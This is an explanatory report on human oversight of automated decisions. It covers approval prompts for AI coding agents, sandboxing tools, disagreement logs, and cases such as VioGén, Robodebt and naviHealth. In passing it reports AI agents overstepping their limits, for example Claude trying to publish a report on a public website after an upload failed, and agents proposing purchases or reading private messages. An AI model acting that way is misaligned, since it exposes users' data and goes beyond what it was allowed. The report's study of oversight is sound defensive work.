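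Developers' own accounts suggest that approving an agent's actions without close review is common, even among those who review its code carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the others, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. A developer who reviews code carefully can still approve a command that deletes data or exposes a password, because the damage may never show up in the code.

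Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents, which matters because heavier users may both hear about more problems and approve more prompts. The sample was not representative and people described their own habits, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern.

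### When people do refuse

People refused far more actions in one experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 Americans who did not work in software to supervise an imaginary assistant through a day of email and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the ones that went beyond the task.

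That is more than four times the refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment, although the actions were much less alarming. The prompts described each action in everyday language and included the amount of money or the recipient. There were only 18 actions, and more than a third were unwanted, so participants had reason to expect something to refuse. A programmer may see hundreds of commands before a dangerous one appears. The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause of the gap in refusal rates, and neither put anyone's real money or data at risk.

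A second group in Yan's experiment saw only ten prompts, because a model had already approved eight harmless actions and left the rest, including all seven unwanted ones, for the participants to decide. This group blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, so reducing the number of prompts did not visibly help. The full set of eighteen prompts may be too small to tire anyone.

The third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information. For each, they chose whether the assistant could always act, had to ask, or could never act. They blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they saw. The assigned task didn't require private information, so a "never" rule for reading it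 would not have interfered with the task, but only 10 of the 35 people chose one.

Yan added people to this last group after random assignment ended, but the result was similar without them. All three groups reported feeling highly in control, so an organisation cannot find out by asking its overseers whether they have control.

### What a prompt leaves out

Even an attentive person can approve a harmful command if the prompt doesn't show what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine instruction to clear out old build files and rebuild a program, which produces the same prompt in two projects. In one project it deletes only files that the computer can recreate, but in the other it deletes the program's source code and saved history, because a file elsewhere in the project defines what "clean" means.

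*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found this problem in 31 of 290 reports of incidents with agents. Automatic approval by users contributed to 80. People write reports when something has gone wrong, so these numbers show that both problems occur but not how often.

Wu, Chen and colleagues built a tool called Caper that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project. It records which files the command changed, which protected files it read and whether it tried to use the network. A second model compares these effects with the user's request, and Caper then keeps the result or restores the earlier state. On 102 tasks that hid harmful behaviour inside an ordinary tool, harm occurred in 7.8% with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked 1% of matching safe tasks.

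One of the six systems was auto mode, but the researchers ran it with another company's model, so the result doesn't fairly measure Anthropic's product. They were also testing their own invention. The underlying point is still sound, and a person could use a list of files about to be deleted at least as well as a model could. Caper cannot undo anything that leaves the isolated copy, such as an email or a payment, so it blocks network access while a command runs.

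### Interrupting the agent

People can also supervise an agent by watching it and stepping in. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of real use, new users of Claude Code automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic also reports that experienced users interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn is one round of work after a user's message).

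Anthropic attributes experienced users' more frequent interruptions to a shift from approving each step to letting the agent run and intervening when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but part of the difference may arise because people who approve each step can stop the agent by saying no, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, on which agents go wrong more often. The study counted interruptions but did not show whether they came in time.

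In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, the most common reasons for interrupting an agent were that it had misunderstood the task (65% of developers), picked a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command. Interrupting seems to work best for mistakes that develop slowly, where a few wasted minutes do little harm, and is a poor defence against a single command that deletes a database in a second.

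### Approving plans and setting limits

If people judge plans better than single commands, they could approve the plan instead of each step. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* recommends this for tasks with dozens of actions. Claude Code's Plan Mode shows the user the agent's plan, which she can edit before the agent acts. A plan is short enough to read, and she can use it to check things such as whether the agent has understood the job.

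But a plan describes what the agent expects to do, and the worst actions are often improvised. Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. A plan to upload the report would not have included that step. Plan approval therefore also needs some control over what happens when the plan fails.

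Limits on what an agent can do can keep a person in control. A sandbox with no internet access would have stopped the public upload no matter how tired the user was, without relying on a model's judgement. Anthropic lets users write rules that forbid particular actions, and these rules apply in every mode, including the one that skips permission checks. An engineering team at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses them to ban the most dangerous kinds of deletion.

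Limits have drawbacks too. Someone has to adjust a sandbox each time the agent needs a new tool, and many tasks require the internet. If the limits are too tight, users will switch them off, as many have done with approval prompts. Limits also don't prevent harm inside the permitted area, where an agent can still delete a day's unsaved work. A saved history or frequent backups protect better against this kind of harm.

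The evidence favours limits on the actions an agent should never take and an automated check for most of the rest. A person can then approve the plan and the few actions that nobody could reverse. If an agent took 500 actions a day and the share of irreversible ones matched the 0.8% that Anthropic estimated for its own service, the person would see four prompts a day. She would have time to read them, provided that each was a plain description of what would be lost, sent or paid if she approved.

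## What should a disagreement log contain, and what can it show?

When someone approves an AI agent's action or signs off a benefit cut, the organisation usually records what they approved, but the record rarely shows whether they would have decided differently without the system. Kaan Esendemir, who designs AI-assisted workflows for large companies, told People Managing People that when someone overrides a system, companies normally store the final outcome but not always the disagreement.

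### What to record

Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* advises organisations to log every oversight decision with the reviewer's identity, the reasons and the time. Those details establish who approved what. To find out whether the reviewer's judgement improves decisions, an organisation also needs to know what the reviewer thought before seeing the AI's output and what happened after the decision.

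The entry below is invented. It comes from a benefits office whose software recommends lower payments when a claimant's income rises.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Case, reviewer and time** | Case 4417, reviewer R12, 9 March, 10:40 |
| **System and version** | Income-matching tool, version 3.2 |
| **System output** | Reduce the monthly payment by £140 |
| **Reviewer's own view, saved before she saw the output** | Leave the payment unchanged |
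| **Evidence used** | Payslips for January and February, and a letter from the employer |
| **Final decision** | Leave the payment unchanged |
| **Reason** | The tool treated a single payment of overdue wages as a regular rise |
| **Later outcome** | 11 May: payslips for March and April show the usual wage, so the override was correct |
| **Managerial response** | 12 March: team leader reported the fault to the developer and reopened 37 similar cases |

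The version matters because developers change their systems, and a reviewer's record with version 3.2 may be a poor guide to how she will do with version 4. The evidence field shows whether she had any independent information. If she lists only the tool's own summary, she had little chance of noticing a mistake in it.

The outcome field will often stay blank for months, so someone has to be responsible for filling it in later. The log should also record how management responded, though organisations may be tempted to leave this out. The response shows whether anyone acted on the disagreement, and it provides evidence if a reviewer later believes that her manager penalised her for disagreeing.

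### What the final decision leaves out

If the office had recorded only "payment unchanged", its records would not show whether the tool recommended no change and the reviewer agreed, the tool recommended a cut and she rejected it, or she intended to cut the payment until the tool's output changed her mind. The office could learn something different from each case.

A list of overrides is better, but it still misses the cases in which a reviewer disagrees with the tool and then adopts its answer. A reviewer might read 100 files and disagree with the tool in 12, keeping her view in five and adopting the tool's answer in seven. The list would contain only the five. If she was right in four of the other seven, she is deferring too much, and the office can discover this only if she recorded her own view first.

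The EDPS suggests asking for this prior decision in non-urgent tasks. The software should hide the output until the reviewer has saved her view, and should not let her edit that view later. An office that doesn't have time to do this for every case could do it for one in ten, chosen at random. Reviewers may think harder about those cases than about the rest, so the results will probably overstate slightly how well they usually judge.

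### Why the override rate is ambiguous

Many organisations would find it easier to count overrides than to study them. The count depends on the system's error rate (e), the share of its errors that people catch (d), and the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly reject (f).

**Override rate = e·d + (1 − e)·f**

Suppose a system gives yes-or-no answers and 10% of them are wrong. One reviewer catches half of the mistakes and never rejects a correct answer. Another pays no attention and rejects 5% of the answers at random. Over 1,000 cases, they would produce these results:

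| | Careful reviewer (d = 50%, f = 0) | Inattentive reviewer (d = 5%, f = 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answers corrected** | 50 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| **Correct answers rejected** | 0 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| **Override rate** | 5% | 5% |
| **Wrong final decisions** | 50 (5%) | 140 (14%) |

Both reviewers override 5% of the answers, but one cuts the number of mistakes from 100 to 50 and the other raises it to 140. With more than two possible answers, the results could be even worse, because a reviewer who correctly rejects an output may replace it with another wrong one.

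Checking the overrides would quickly distinguish these two people, since all 50 of the careful reviewer's were right and only five of the other's were. But it would not show how many of the system's mistakes either of them missed. An office that knows only about the 50 correct overrides can't tell whether the system made 50 mistakes and the reviewer caught them all, or made 500 and she caught a tenth.

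The override rate can also change when the reviewer works just as carefully as before. If the developer halves the system's error rate and the careful reviewer still catches half of the mistakes, her override rate falls from 5% to 2.5%. A manager who looked only at the rate might conclude that she had stopped paying attention. A sudden change is still worth investigating, because it suggests that the system, the cases or the reviewers have changed.

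### Overridden drug alerts

Hospitals have studied overrides for longer than most organisations. Their prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, dangerous drug combinations and unsuitable doses, and records when a doctor dismisses a warning. Van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed earlier studies in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006) and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of these warnings.

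Many overrides are reasonable because many alerts are irrelevant to the patient. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined 157,483 alerts, of which clinicians had overridden 53%. The researchers judged a sample of the overrides against set criteria and considered about half appropriate.

The share of overrides judged appropriate varied widely by type of alert. Clinicians overrode 77% of the allergy alerts and 78% of the recommendations about patients' kidney function, but the researchers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney overrides. A hospital that looked only at override rates would have treated these as the same problem. If it also reviewed the reasons for the overrides and the patients' records, it could remove many of the allergy alerts and find out why doctors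 ignored the advice about kidneys.

Experts can judge whether an override was appropriate, but its effect on the patient has to be checked separately. Wong, Amato and colleagues (2018), in *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit*, followed what happened after 2,448 overridden alerts. They identified actual or potential harm from a drug after 16.5 of every 100 overrides judged inappropriate, compared with 2.7 of every 100 judged appropriate. The two groups of patients may have differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that the experts' criteria helped distinguish riskier overrides from safer ones.

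These alerts come from fairly simple software that interrupts doctors after they have chosen a drug. Because the doctors have already formed their own view, overriding the system is easier for them than for someone who starts with its recommendation.

### Spain's VioGén system

Spanish police use a tool called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man reported for violence against his partner or former partner will attack her again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software adds up the weighted answers and assigns a risk level, which determines the protection police must provide. Police have made more than eight million assessments since 2007, and over 100,000 cases were active in January 2026, according to El País' *El sistema Viogén ampliará sus indicadores de riesgo* (2026).

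Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that officers followed VioGén's recommendations in 95% of cases, a figure it takes from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also dates the figure to 2014. The EDPS cites it as the audit's own finding. The interior ministry has revised the questionnaire more than once since 2014, so the figure describes how officers used an early version.

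Officers may raise a risk level but may not lower it. The Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), in effect since 30 June 2025, keeps this restriction and allows officers to raise a level when they see signs of danger that the questionnaire does not cover. An officer who thinks a level is too high cannot change it, so she is counted as agreeing. Some of the 95% may therefore be disagreement that officers could not express.

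Since officers can correct only underestimates, e in the formula should be the share of cases that the software rates too low. If it rated 5% of cases too low and officers raised the level in exactly those cases, their override rate would be 5% and they would have corrected every underestimate. If it rated 20% too low and officers raised the level in one case in 20 at random, the override rate would also be 5%, but 19% of the women would still have too low a level.

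Outsiders cannot tell which of these is closer to the truth. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprinted New York Times investigation, reported that the government had not released comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness and had refused to allow an outside audit of the algorithm. Eticas had to work from interviews and public records. El Español's *VioGén 2.0, el nuevo sistema del Gobierno que 'blinda' a víctimas* (2026) reports that a team at Miguel Hernández University is now testing how well the questionnaire predicts further violence. This should help to establish e, but estimating d and f would also require comparing the software's original levels with the changes officers made.

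Even a correct level is hard to define. Eticas reports that VioGén's designers set the thresholds between levels partly to match the resources available for protection. This complicates a dispute from October 2026. *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos* (López Quiroga, 2026) reports that Madrid's regional government requested an urgent review because only 1% of active cases had a high or extreme level. The national share was already similarly low in 2021, at 0.85%. A low share may mean that the software underestimates the danger, but neither the share nor the 95% is enough to establish that.

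The officers' reasons for raising a level could be more useful than the rate at which they did so. In January 2026 the ministry was planning to add new indicators to the questionnaire, including attempted strangulation, digital violence and threats to kill the children. Officers who had raised a level for reasons like these may already have shown that the questionnaire was missing them. If officers raised the level in even 1% of the eight million assessments, a log would contain about 80,000 raised levels.

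### How to estimate what reviewers catch and miss

An organisation that wants to know d and f has to check some of its agreements as well as its overrides. It can then calculate:

- **d** = correct overrides ÷ (correct overrides + wrong agreements)
- **f** = wrong overrides ÷ (wrong overrides + correct agreements)

The inattentive reviewer overrode 50 answers and agreed with 950. The office checks all 50 overrides and finds that five were correct. It then draws 200 of her agreements at random and finds 20 mistakes, which suggests about 95 mistakes among the full 950. This gives d = 5 ÷ (5 + 95) = 5%, and f = 45 ÷ (45 + 855) = 5%. The sample is small, so d could plausibly be from about 3% to 7%, but the office can be confident that she catches very few mistakes.

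The EDPS recommends checking more cases where the risk or the system's uncertainty is high, and making sure the sample represents different groups of people. An office that does this has to weight its results. If it checks half of its high-risk cases and a tenth of the others, each checked high-risk case represents two cases and each other checked case represents ten. The EDPS also points out that sampling usually finds harm after it has happened and doesn't help people whose cases aren't sampled.

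To use the formulas, the office also needs a way to decide which answers were wrong. **Outcome follow-up** compares each decision with later events, as in the benefits example, where the next two payslips showed which answer was right. It works badly when the outcome is rare. VioGén, for example, includes a scale that flags cases at risk of ending in a killing. The scale's developers reported that it flagged 84% of the cases that ended in a killing and cleared 60% of those that did not. Eticas counts 70,723 police reports of partner violence in Spain in the first half of 2021 and 21 killings. Even if all 21 women had previously gone to the police, only about one flagged case in 1,600 would have ended in a killing, so an officer who privately dismissed every flag would almost always appear to be right.

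In a **blind second review**, another person judges the same file without seeing the system's output or the first reviewer's decision. The office should mix overrides with agreements so the second reviewer cannot guess which she has been given. Her own mistakes can distort the estimated error rate. If 5% of agreements are wrong and she misjudges one file in ten, she will report that about 14% are wrong. A third person with more evidence should therefore decide the files on which the two reviewers disagree. This does not help much if all three tend to make the same mistakes.

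**Planted test cases** avoid the problem because the organisation knows the right answer from the start. In airport security, threat image projection inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable times, and the screener learns at once whether she found or missed them. The experiment that swapped a dangerous command into programmers' permission prompts used the same method. A benefits office could add 40 invented files with a known mistake in the tool's output. If a reviewer caught ten, d would be about 25%, with a plausible range from 14% to 40%. The office would also need files with correct outputs to estimate f, and a safeguard to stop any invented decision from taking effect.

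People may do better on these tests than on real work. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searched cluttered images for particular objects. They missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. So an office that plants mistakes more often than they occur naturally will make its reviewers more alert, and it will overestimate how many real mistakes they catch. Planted mistakes may also be more obvious than real ones, so it helps to copy them from past failures. Staff should know that the office runs these tests, though not necessarily when, because they may otherwise see them as a trap.

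### Outcomes that never happen

Some decisions remove the evidence that would show whether they were right. If a recruiter hires an applicant the system recommended rejecting, the employer can see how well she does the job, but if the recruiter rejects someone the system recommended hiring, the employer doesn't get to see the applicant's work. A log of hiring decisions will therefore contain good evidence about overrides in favour of applicants and hardly any about overrides against them. The bail study had the same problem with detained defendants.

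An employer can recover some of the missing evidence by interviewing a few applicants at random from those it would have rejected. This is a small burden when the decision is easy to undo, but unacceptable when the stakes are high. Eticas cites researchers who consider a control group impossible for VioGén on legal, ethical and social grounds, because some women would have to go without protection that police believed they needed.

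Protection also changes the outcome. If no attack follows after an officer raises a woman's risk level and police watch the man more closely, the officer may have prevented an attack or may have overestimated the danger, and the log entry would be the same either way. VioGén's historical data are also incomplete, because they mostly reflect new arrests and convictions, and police never learn of many attacks.

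Even after a killing, the record may not show which step failed. Between 2009 and 2019, 126 of the women killed by a partner or former partner in the regions that use VioGén had previously gone to the police, and 71 of them had no protection order. Eticas counts these 71 as cases that VioGén rated too low, but acknowledges that its data reflect the whole process, including the judge's decision. The software might have set a low risk level that an officer accepted, or an officer might have raised the level and a judge still refused an order. A log that kept the original level, the officer's change and the court's decision would distinguish these cases.

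Since 2025 a specialised police unit has had to add a full report to VioGén after every killing or attempted killing linked to partner violence. Borraz (2026), in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*, reports that the interior ministry has analysed dozens of murders and attempted murders and is preparing a new protocol for the next government to introduce. Such reviews are a good way to find warning signs that the questionnaire misses. But the same signs may also be common in cases that end safely, and an analyst cannot tell from reports on killings and attempted killings alone.

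### Who has to give reasons

A log is much more useful if it includes reasons, and the obvious rule is to ask for a reason whenever someone overrides the system. The EDPS mentions that reviewers may have to explain why they reject an output. The Polish job centres had this rule, and counsellors seldom overrode the program. As People Managing People observes, only an override there created a record that a manager would have to answer for. The counsellors were also short of time, so nobody can say how much having to write a justification discouraged overrides.

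A medical trial provides a better test, though it did not involve AI. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) examined prescribing for infections that antibiotics do not help. In some practices, doctors who prescribed an antibiotic anyway had to type a justification, which went into the patient's record. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% in these practices and from 24.1% to 13.1% in the comparison group. After adjustment for the general decline, the estimated effect of requiring a justification was a reduction of seven percentage points.

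The doctors in this trial could avoid the extra work by not prescribing, which was usually the right decision, but a reviewer avoids it by agreeing with the system, even when the system is wrong. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of the system's mistakes and wrongly rejects 4% of its correct answers, and that having to explain each rejection halves both figures. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, the share of wrong final decisions rises from 7.6% to 8.8%. If it is wrong only 2% of the time, the share falls from about 4.7% to 3.4%. Asking only dissenters for reasons can therefore be a reasonable way to discourage careless overrides of a very accurate system, but it is a poor choice when nobody has established how accurate the system is.

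An office can get reasons without favouring agreement by choosing in advance which cases need an explanation. The software could select one case in five at random and ask for a short explanation whatever the reviewer decides. In any other case, she could override the system with a single click and add a reason if she wanted to. The office would lose some explanations, but it could go back and ask about an override that turned out to matter. A short list of common reasons with a free-text box would also save time, provided the list includes "none of these".

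This design does not suit every decision. A public office may have a legal duty to give the affected person reasons, and a doctor who departs from a safety warning should normally note why for colleagues who treat the patient later. In those cases, the organisation can reduce the imbalance by asking for an equally short note when someone follows the system.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires much less than a disagreement log. Article 12 requires developers to build high-risk systems that automatically record events, to help people trace risks and monitor how the systems work. Articles 19 and 26 require developers and the organisations that use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. These duties will apply to hiring and benefits tools from December 2027.

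Article 12 does not generally require a record of whether a person disagreed or why. Its requirements are more specific for remote biometric identification, where logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result. But the Act does not require a record of what the verifiers thought before they saw the match.

An organisation could therefore comply with the logging rules and still be unable to tell whether its overseers correct anything. It also has to ensure that overseers have the competence and authority to do their job, which would be hard to show without some record of their disagreements. Six months may be too short for the outcome field, since a mistake such as a missed cancer can take years to be discovered.

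The Act may not apply to VioGén. Its high-risk list includes police tools that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, but the Ministerio del Interior stresses that VioGén does not learn from data or adjust its own thresholds. Some simple formulas fall outside the Act's definition of AI, and the courts have not yet settled which ones.

### When the log becomes surveillance

The same records that reveal a faulty system also show how often each employee disagreed with it and how often she was wrong. A manager could easily use them to rank staff, often unfairly. If three of a reviewer's six overrides were mistakes, her true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Experienced staff may also look worse because they get the hardest cases. Reviewers who expect to be ranked have good reason to override only when they are certain, or to work around the system out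 of sight, as some Polish counsellors did.

Yet organisations have a legitimate interest in individual results, which were the only way to identify the better judges in the bail study. One compromise is to store a code instead of a name, as in the entry for reviewer R12, and have someone outside the reviewer's line of management hold the key. Managers would see results for whole teams, and each reviewer would get her own results for training. The organisation could list in writing the few situations, such as suspected fraud, in which someone may link a code to a name. Codes would not hide reviewers' identities in a team of three, because everyone would know whose code was whose.

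The EDPS recommends that organisations investigate the alerts, procedures and workload behind a failure before they blame the operator. If a reviewer missed a warning because she received 300 that morning, the organisation should use the log to reduce the number of warnings.

Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, also limits what employers can do with these records, because a code still relates to an identifiable employee. An employer has to tell staff what the log is for, keep no more data than it needs, and generally avoid reusing the data for an incompatible purpose. The log also contains information about the people the decisions affect, so it should refer to claimants' documents rather than copy them. In health care, some laws restrict sharing clinicians' override data.

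If an employer uses a second AI system to analyse the log and evaluate staff, that system can itself count as high-risk under the AI Act. Employers will have to inform affected workers and their representatives before using any high-risk system at work. In Germany, works councils, which employees elect to represent them, already have a say over technology that can monitor staff, so they can insist on agreeing who may see a disagreement log, and for what purpose, before the employer starts to keep one.

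## Why do staff who may overrule a system hold back?

A disagreement log can show that a reviewer reached her own answer and then adopted the system's, but it may not show why. She may have switched because agreeing is safer for her. If she follows a wrong output, she shares the blame with the system, its developer and the managers who chose it, whereas she alone is blamed for overriding a correct one. The EDPS also suggests that overseers may hold back because they fear the consequences, particularly if the system later proves right, but it gives no figures on how often this happens.

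### A worked example

This table uses invented numbers to illustrate how bad each outcome is for a benefits reviewer personally. The points stand for criticism, extra work and damage to her career. Every override scores at least five points because she has to write a justification.

| | The output was wrong | The output was right |
|---|---|---|
| **She follows it** | 25 | 0 |
| **She overrides it** | 5 | 105 |

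Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that an output is wrong. She loses 15 points on average if she follows it (60% of 25) and 45 if she overrides it (60% of 5 plus 40% of 105), so she is better off following an output that she believes is probably wrong. Overriding is better for her only when she is more than 84% sure that the output is wrong. If following a wrong output and overriding a correct one harm claimants equally, they would be better served if she overrode whenever she was more than 50% sure.

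A conscientious reviewer faces the same problem. If she cares enough about claimants to count either mistake as 50 points worse, it makes sense for her to override only once she is about 69% sure the system is wrong, which is better but still too cautious.

When she and the system make the same mistake, it may also be less likely to come to light, because nobody has a reason to reopen a case in which her decision matched the output. If only half of these mistakes come to light, following a wrong output loses her 12.5 points on average instead of 25. In the original example, she would then have to be about 93% sure the output was wrong before an override was worth the risk.

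All of this depends on the employer treating the two mistakes differently. If she also lost 100 points for following a wrong output, she would override at about 53%. Some professionals don't seem to feel much pressure to agree. Doctors, for example, have the authority to choose a treatment, and they often dismiss drug-safety alerts even though the software records the dismissals.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with their annual tax records. It often assumed that people had earned the same amount every fortnight, so those with irregular work could appear to owe money when they didn't. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023), a guide to the royal commission's findings, notes that the department behind the scheme had an early warning from its own 2014 analysis, in which just over 95% of the debts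 calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff worked out by hand.

The royal commission found that staff in the department's compliance branch were under growing pressure in 2014 to carry out more reviews. It also found that after the online system started in July 2016, a continued focus on "savings and numbers" meant that stopping was never an option. These findings describe the branch and the department as a whole, and the evidence about individual targets is weaker. A former compliance officer, who worked there for part of 2015, told the commission under a pseudonym that a spreadsheet ranked staff by the calls they made and the debts they raised, and that managers told staff it was not their role to question policy. If he is right, an officer who stopped to check a doubtful debt would have risked a lower ranking even when her doubts were correct.

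Some staff objected anyway. In early 2016, compliance officer Colleen Taylor wrote to her supervisor and a help desk that staff were being asked "to ignore evidence that no debt exists", as The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* recounts. She took her concerns to her director and, in January 2017, to the head of the department, who failed to engage with them, according to the royal commission. Taylor retired in mid-2017, The Canberra Times reports. Colleagues who watched this could have concluded that objecting took a lot of effort and changed nothing, even if nobody punished her.

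A more senior official described a harsher response. Tenille Collins, a director in the department, told the commission that in December 2016 she switched off the step that automatically raised debts against people who had not replied to letters. She said her superior screamed at her for about an hour after finding out, and had threatened her job many times. Collins believed the automatic step returned some months later. Her superior died in 2021, so the commission could not hear her side.

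Other evidence suggests that this fear was widespread and lasted for years. According to SBS, a later taskforce on breaches of the public service code of conduct described an intimidating leadership under which staff felt unable to raise risks. In 2023, staff who sent accounts to the royal commission still withheld their names because they feared repercussions (Johnson, 2023).

Robodebt is an imperfect test of the payoff argument because it is unclear how much staff could override. The EDPS writes that they could do so in theory, but a Senate committee, quoted in the blog post *Robodebt* (2022), found that staff could not override automated processes. In 2017 the government added a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging, yet averaging still contributed to roughly 52% to 66% of debts over the next three financial years. The staff at that step were carrying out a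 policy that allowed averaging, so refusing to use it would have meant defying their employer as well as correcting a calculation.

Senior officials faced consequences much later. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) opened its investigation in April 2025, almost ten years after the robodebt scheme began. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*, it found that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four. An employee deciding whether to object in 2016 would have weighed a manager's anger that week against a possible penalty years later, probably for someone more senior.

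### naviHealth

The American company naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, managed rehabilitation for Medicare Advantage plans, private health plans for older and disabled people. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimated how long each patient would need to stay in a nursing home. According to Ars Technica, internal documents used in a 2023 investigation by the health news site STAT showed that the company told case managers in 2022 to keep stays within 3% of the predicted number of days, and narrowed the margin to 1% in 2023.

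The algorithm predicted a stay of 16.6 days for one patient, so a 3% margin is about 12 hours and a 1% margin is about four. Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI* calls the 1% figure an overall target, so the company may have measured it across many patients. Even then, case managers would have little room to disagree with the algorithm. If a case manager had 20 patients with predicted stays of 17 days each, their combined stays could exceed the predictions by only 3.4 days. A single patient who needed four more days would put her over the limit unless others left early.

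Ars Technica reports that case managers who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal. One of them, Lynch, told STAT that the company fired her for missing it and for falling behind on paperwork. With two reasons given, it is hard to know how much the target contributed to her firing.

Employees who argued for a patient also seem to have achieved little. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024) says the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm even when employees argued that a patient needed more time. According to Ross and Herman, who reported the investigation, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day prediction when asserting that the patient no longer met the criteria for coverage.

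This target would discourage overrides even more than the penalties in the table, because it penalises a case manager for overriding the prediction even when she is right. Suppose the employer adds 30 points to the penalty for every override. Correctly overriding a wrong prediction would then carry a penalty of 35 points, and following it 25, so even a case manager who is certain that the prediction is wrong would do better to follow it.

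Staff who could lose their jobs for missing the algorithm's prediction had good reason to treat it as a rule, even if managers sincerely regarded it as a guide. UnitedHealth and naviHealth told STAT that the algorithm was only a guide, and a naviHealth spokesperson told KFF Health News that the company did not use it to make coverage decisions and that its predictions "are estimates only". An insurer has a legitimate reason to watch for unnecessarily long stays, but a margin of a few hours makes sense only if the algorithm can predict recovery that precisely, which seems unlikely for an individual patient.

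Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the company used the algorithm in place of doctors' judgement. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. He did not rule on whether the algorithm had determined the denials.

### What nurses report

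Some nurses say they need permission to override a system. In a 2023 survey of 1,042 registered nurses by National Nurses United, an American union, 24% said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interests. Among those nurses, 17% said they could override it, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. The union campaigns on this issue, and the survey did not check nurses' accounts against hospitals' rules. The last three figures come from only about 250 people.

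Senator Ed Markey told a Senate hearing that some nurses need permission from a supervisor "three floors away" to override clinical software, and that employers have sanctioned health workers for disagreeing with an algorithm, MeriTalk reports. His testimony is second-hand and names no hospital, and he supports new legislation. Needing permission could discourage overrides even if supervisors always agreed, because a nurse with several patients may not have time to find one. But the Allegheny County screeners often overrode their tool despite a similar rule.

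In Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575*, Liz Ortega, a California legislator who is also proposing a law, says nurses have told her that they get the blame if they follow a wrong output and risk retaliation if they override it. In the payoff argument, by contrast, following the system offers some protection. The article also quotes an emergency doctor who often wants to delete much of what an AI tool suggests about diagnosis and treatment. One doctor's account is weak evidence, but employees with more professional authority may well find it easier to disagree.

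### The moral crumple zone

Following a system may not protect staff from blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In her analogy, the operator protects the technology and the company behind it by taking the blame, even though the operator may have had little control over what happened.

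One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that automation had left them poorly prepared to take over. The EDPS quotes her view that people do badly when they must intervene in an emergency at the last minute.

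A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how unevenly blame can fall. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Investigators criticised her but also found that Uber had done too little to keep its drivers attentive. Prosecutors did not charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was only partly responsible for the crash, but she was the only one to face a criminal penalty.

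If the nearest person always absorbed the blame, following a wrong output would hurt her about as much as overriding a correct one, and she would have little selfish reason to defer. The two accounts may apply to different kinds of harm. Elish's cases are mostly like a fatal crash, after which investigators look for someone who could have prevented it. Most office decisions are more like a benefits office underpaying someone by £20 a week, where there may be no investigation and the reviewer who agreed with the system may never hear of the mistake.

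### How mock jurors assign blame

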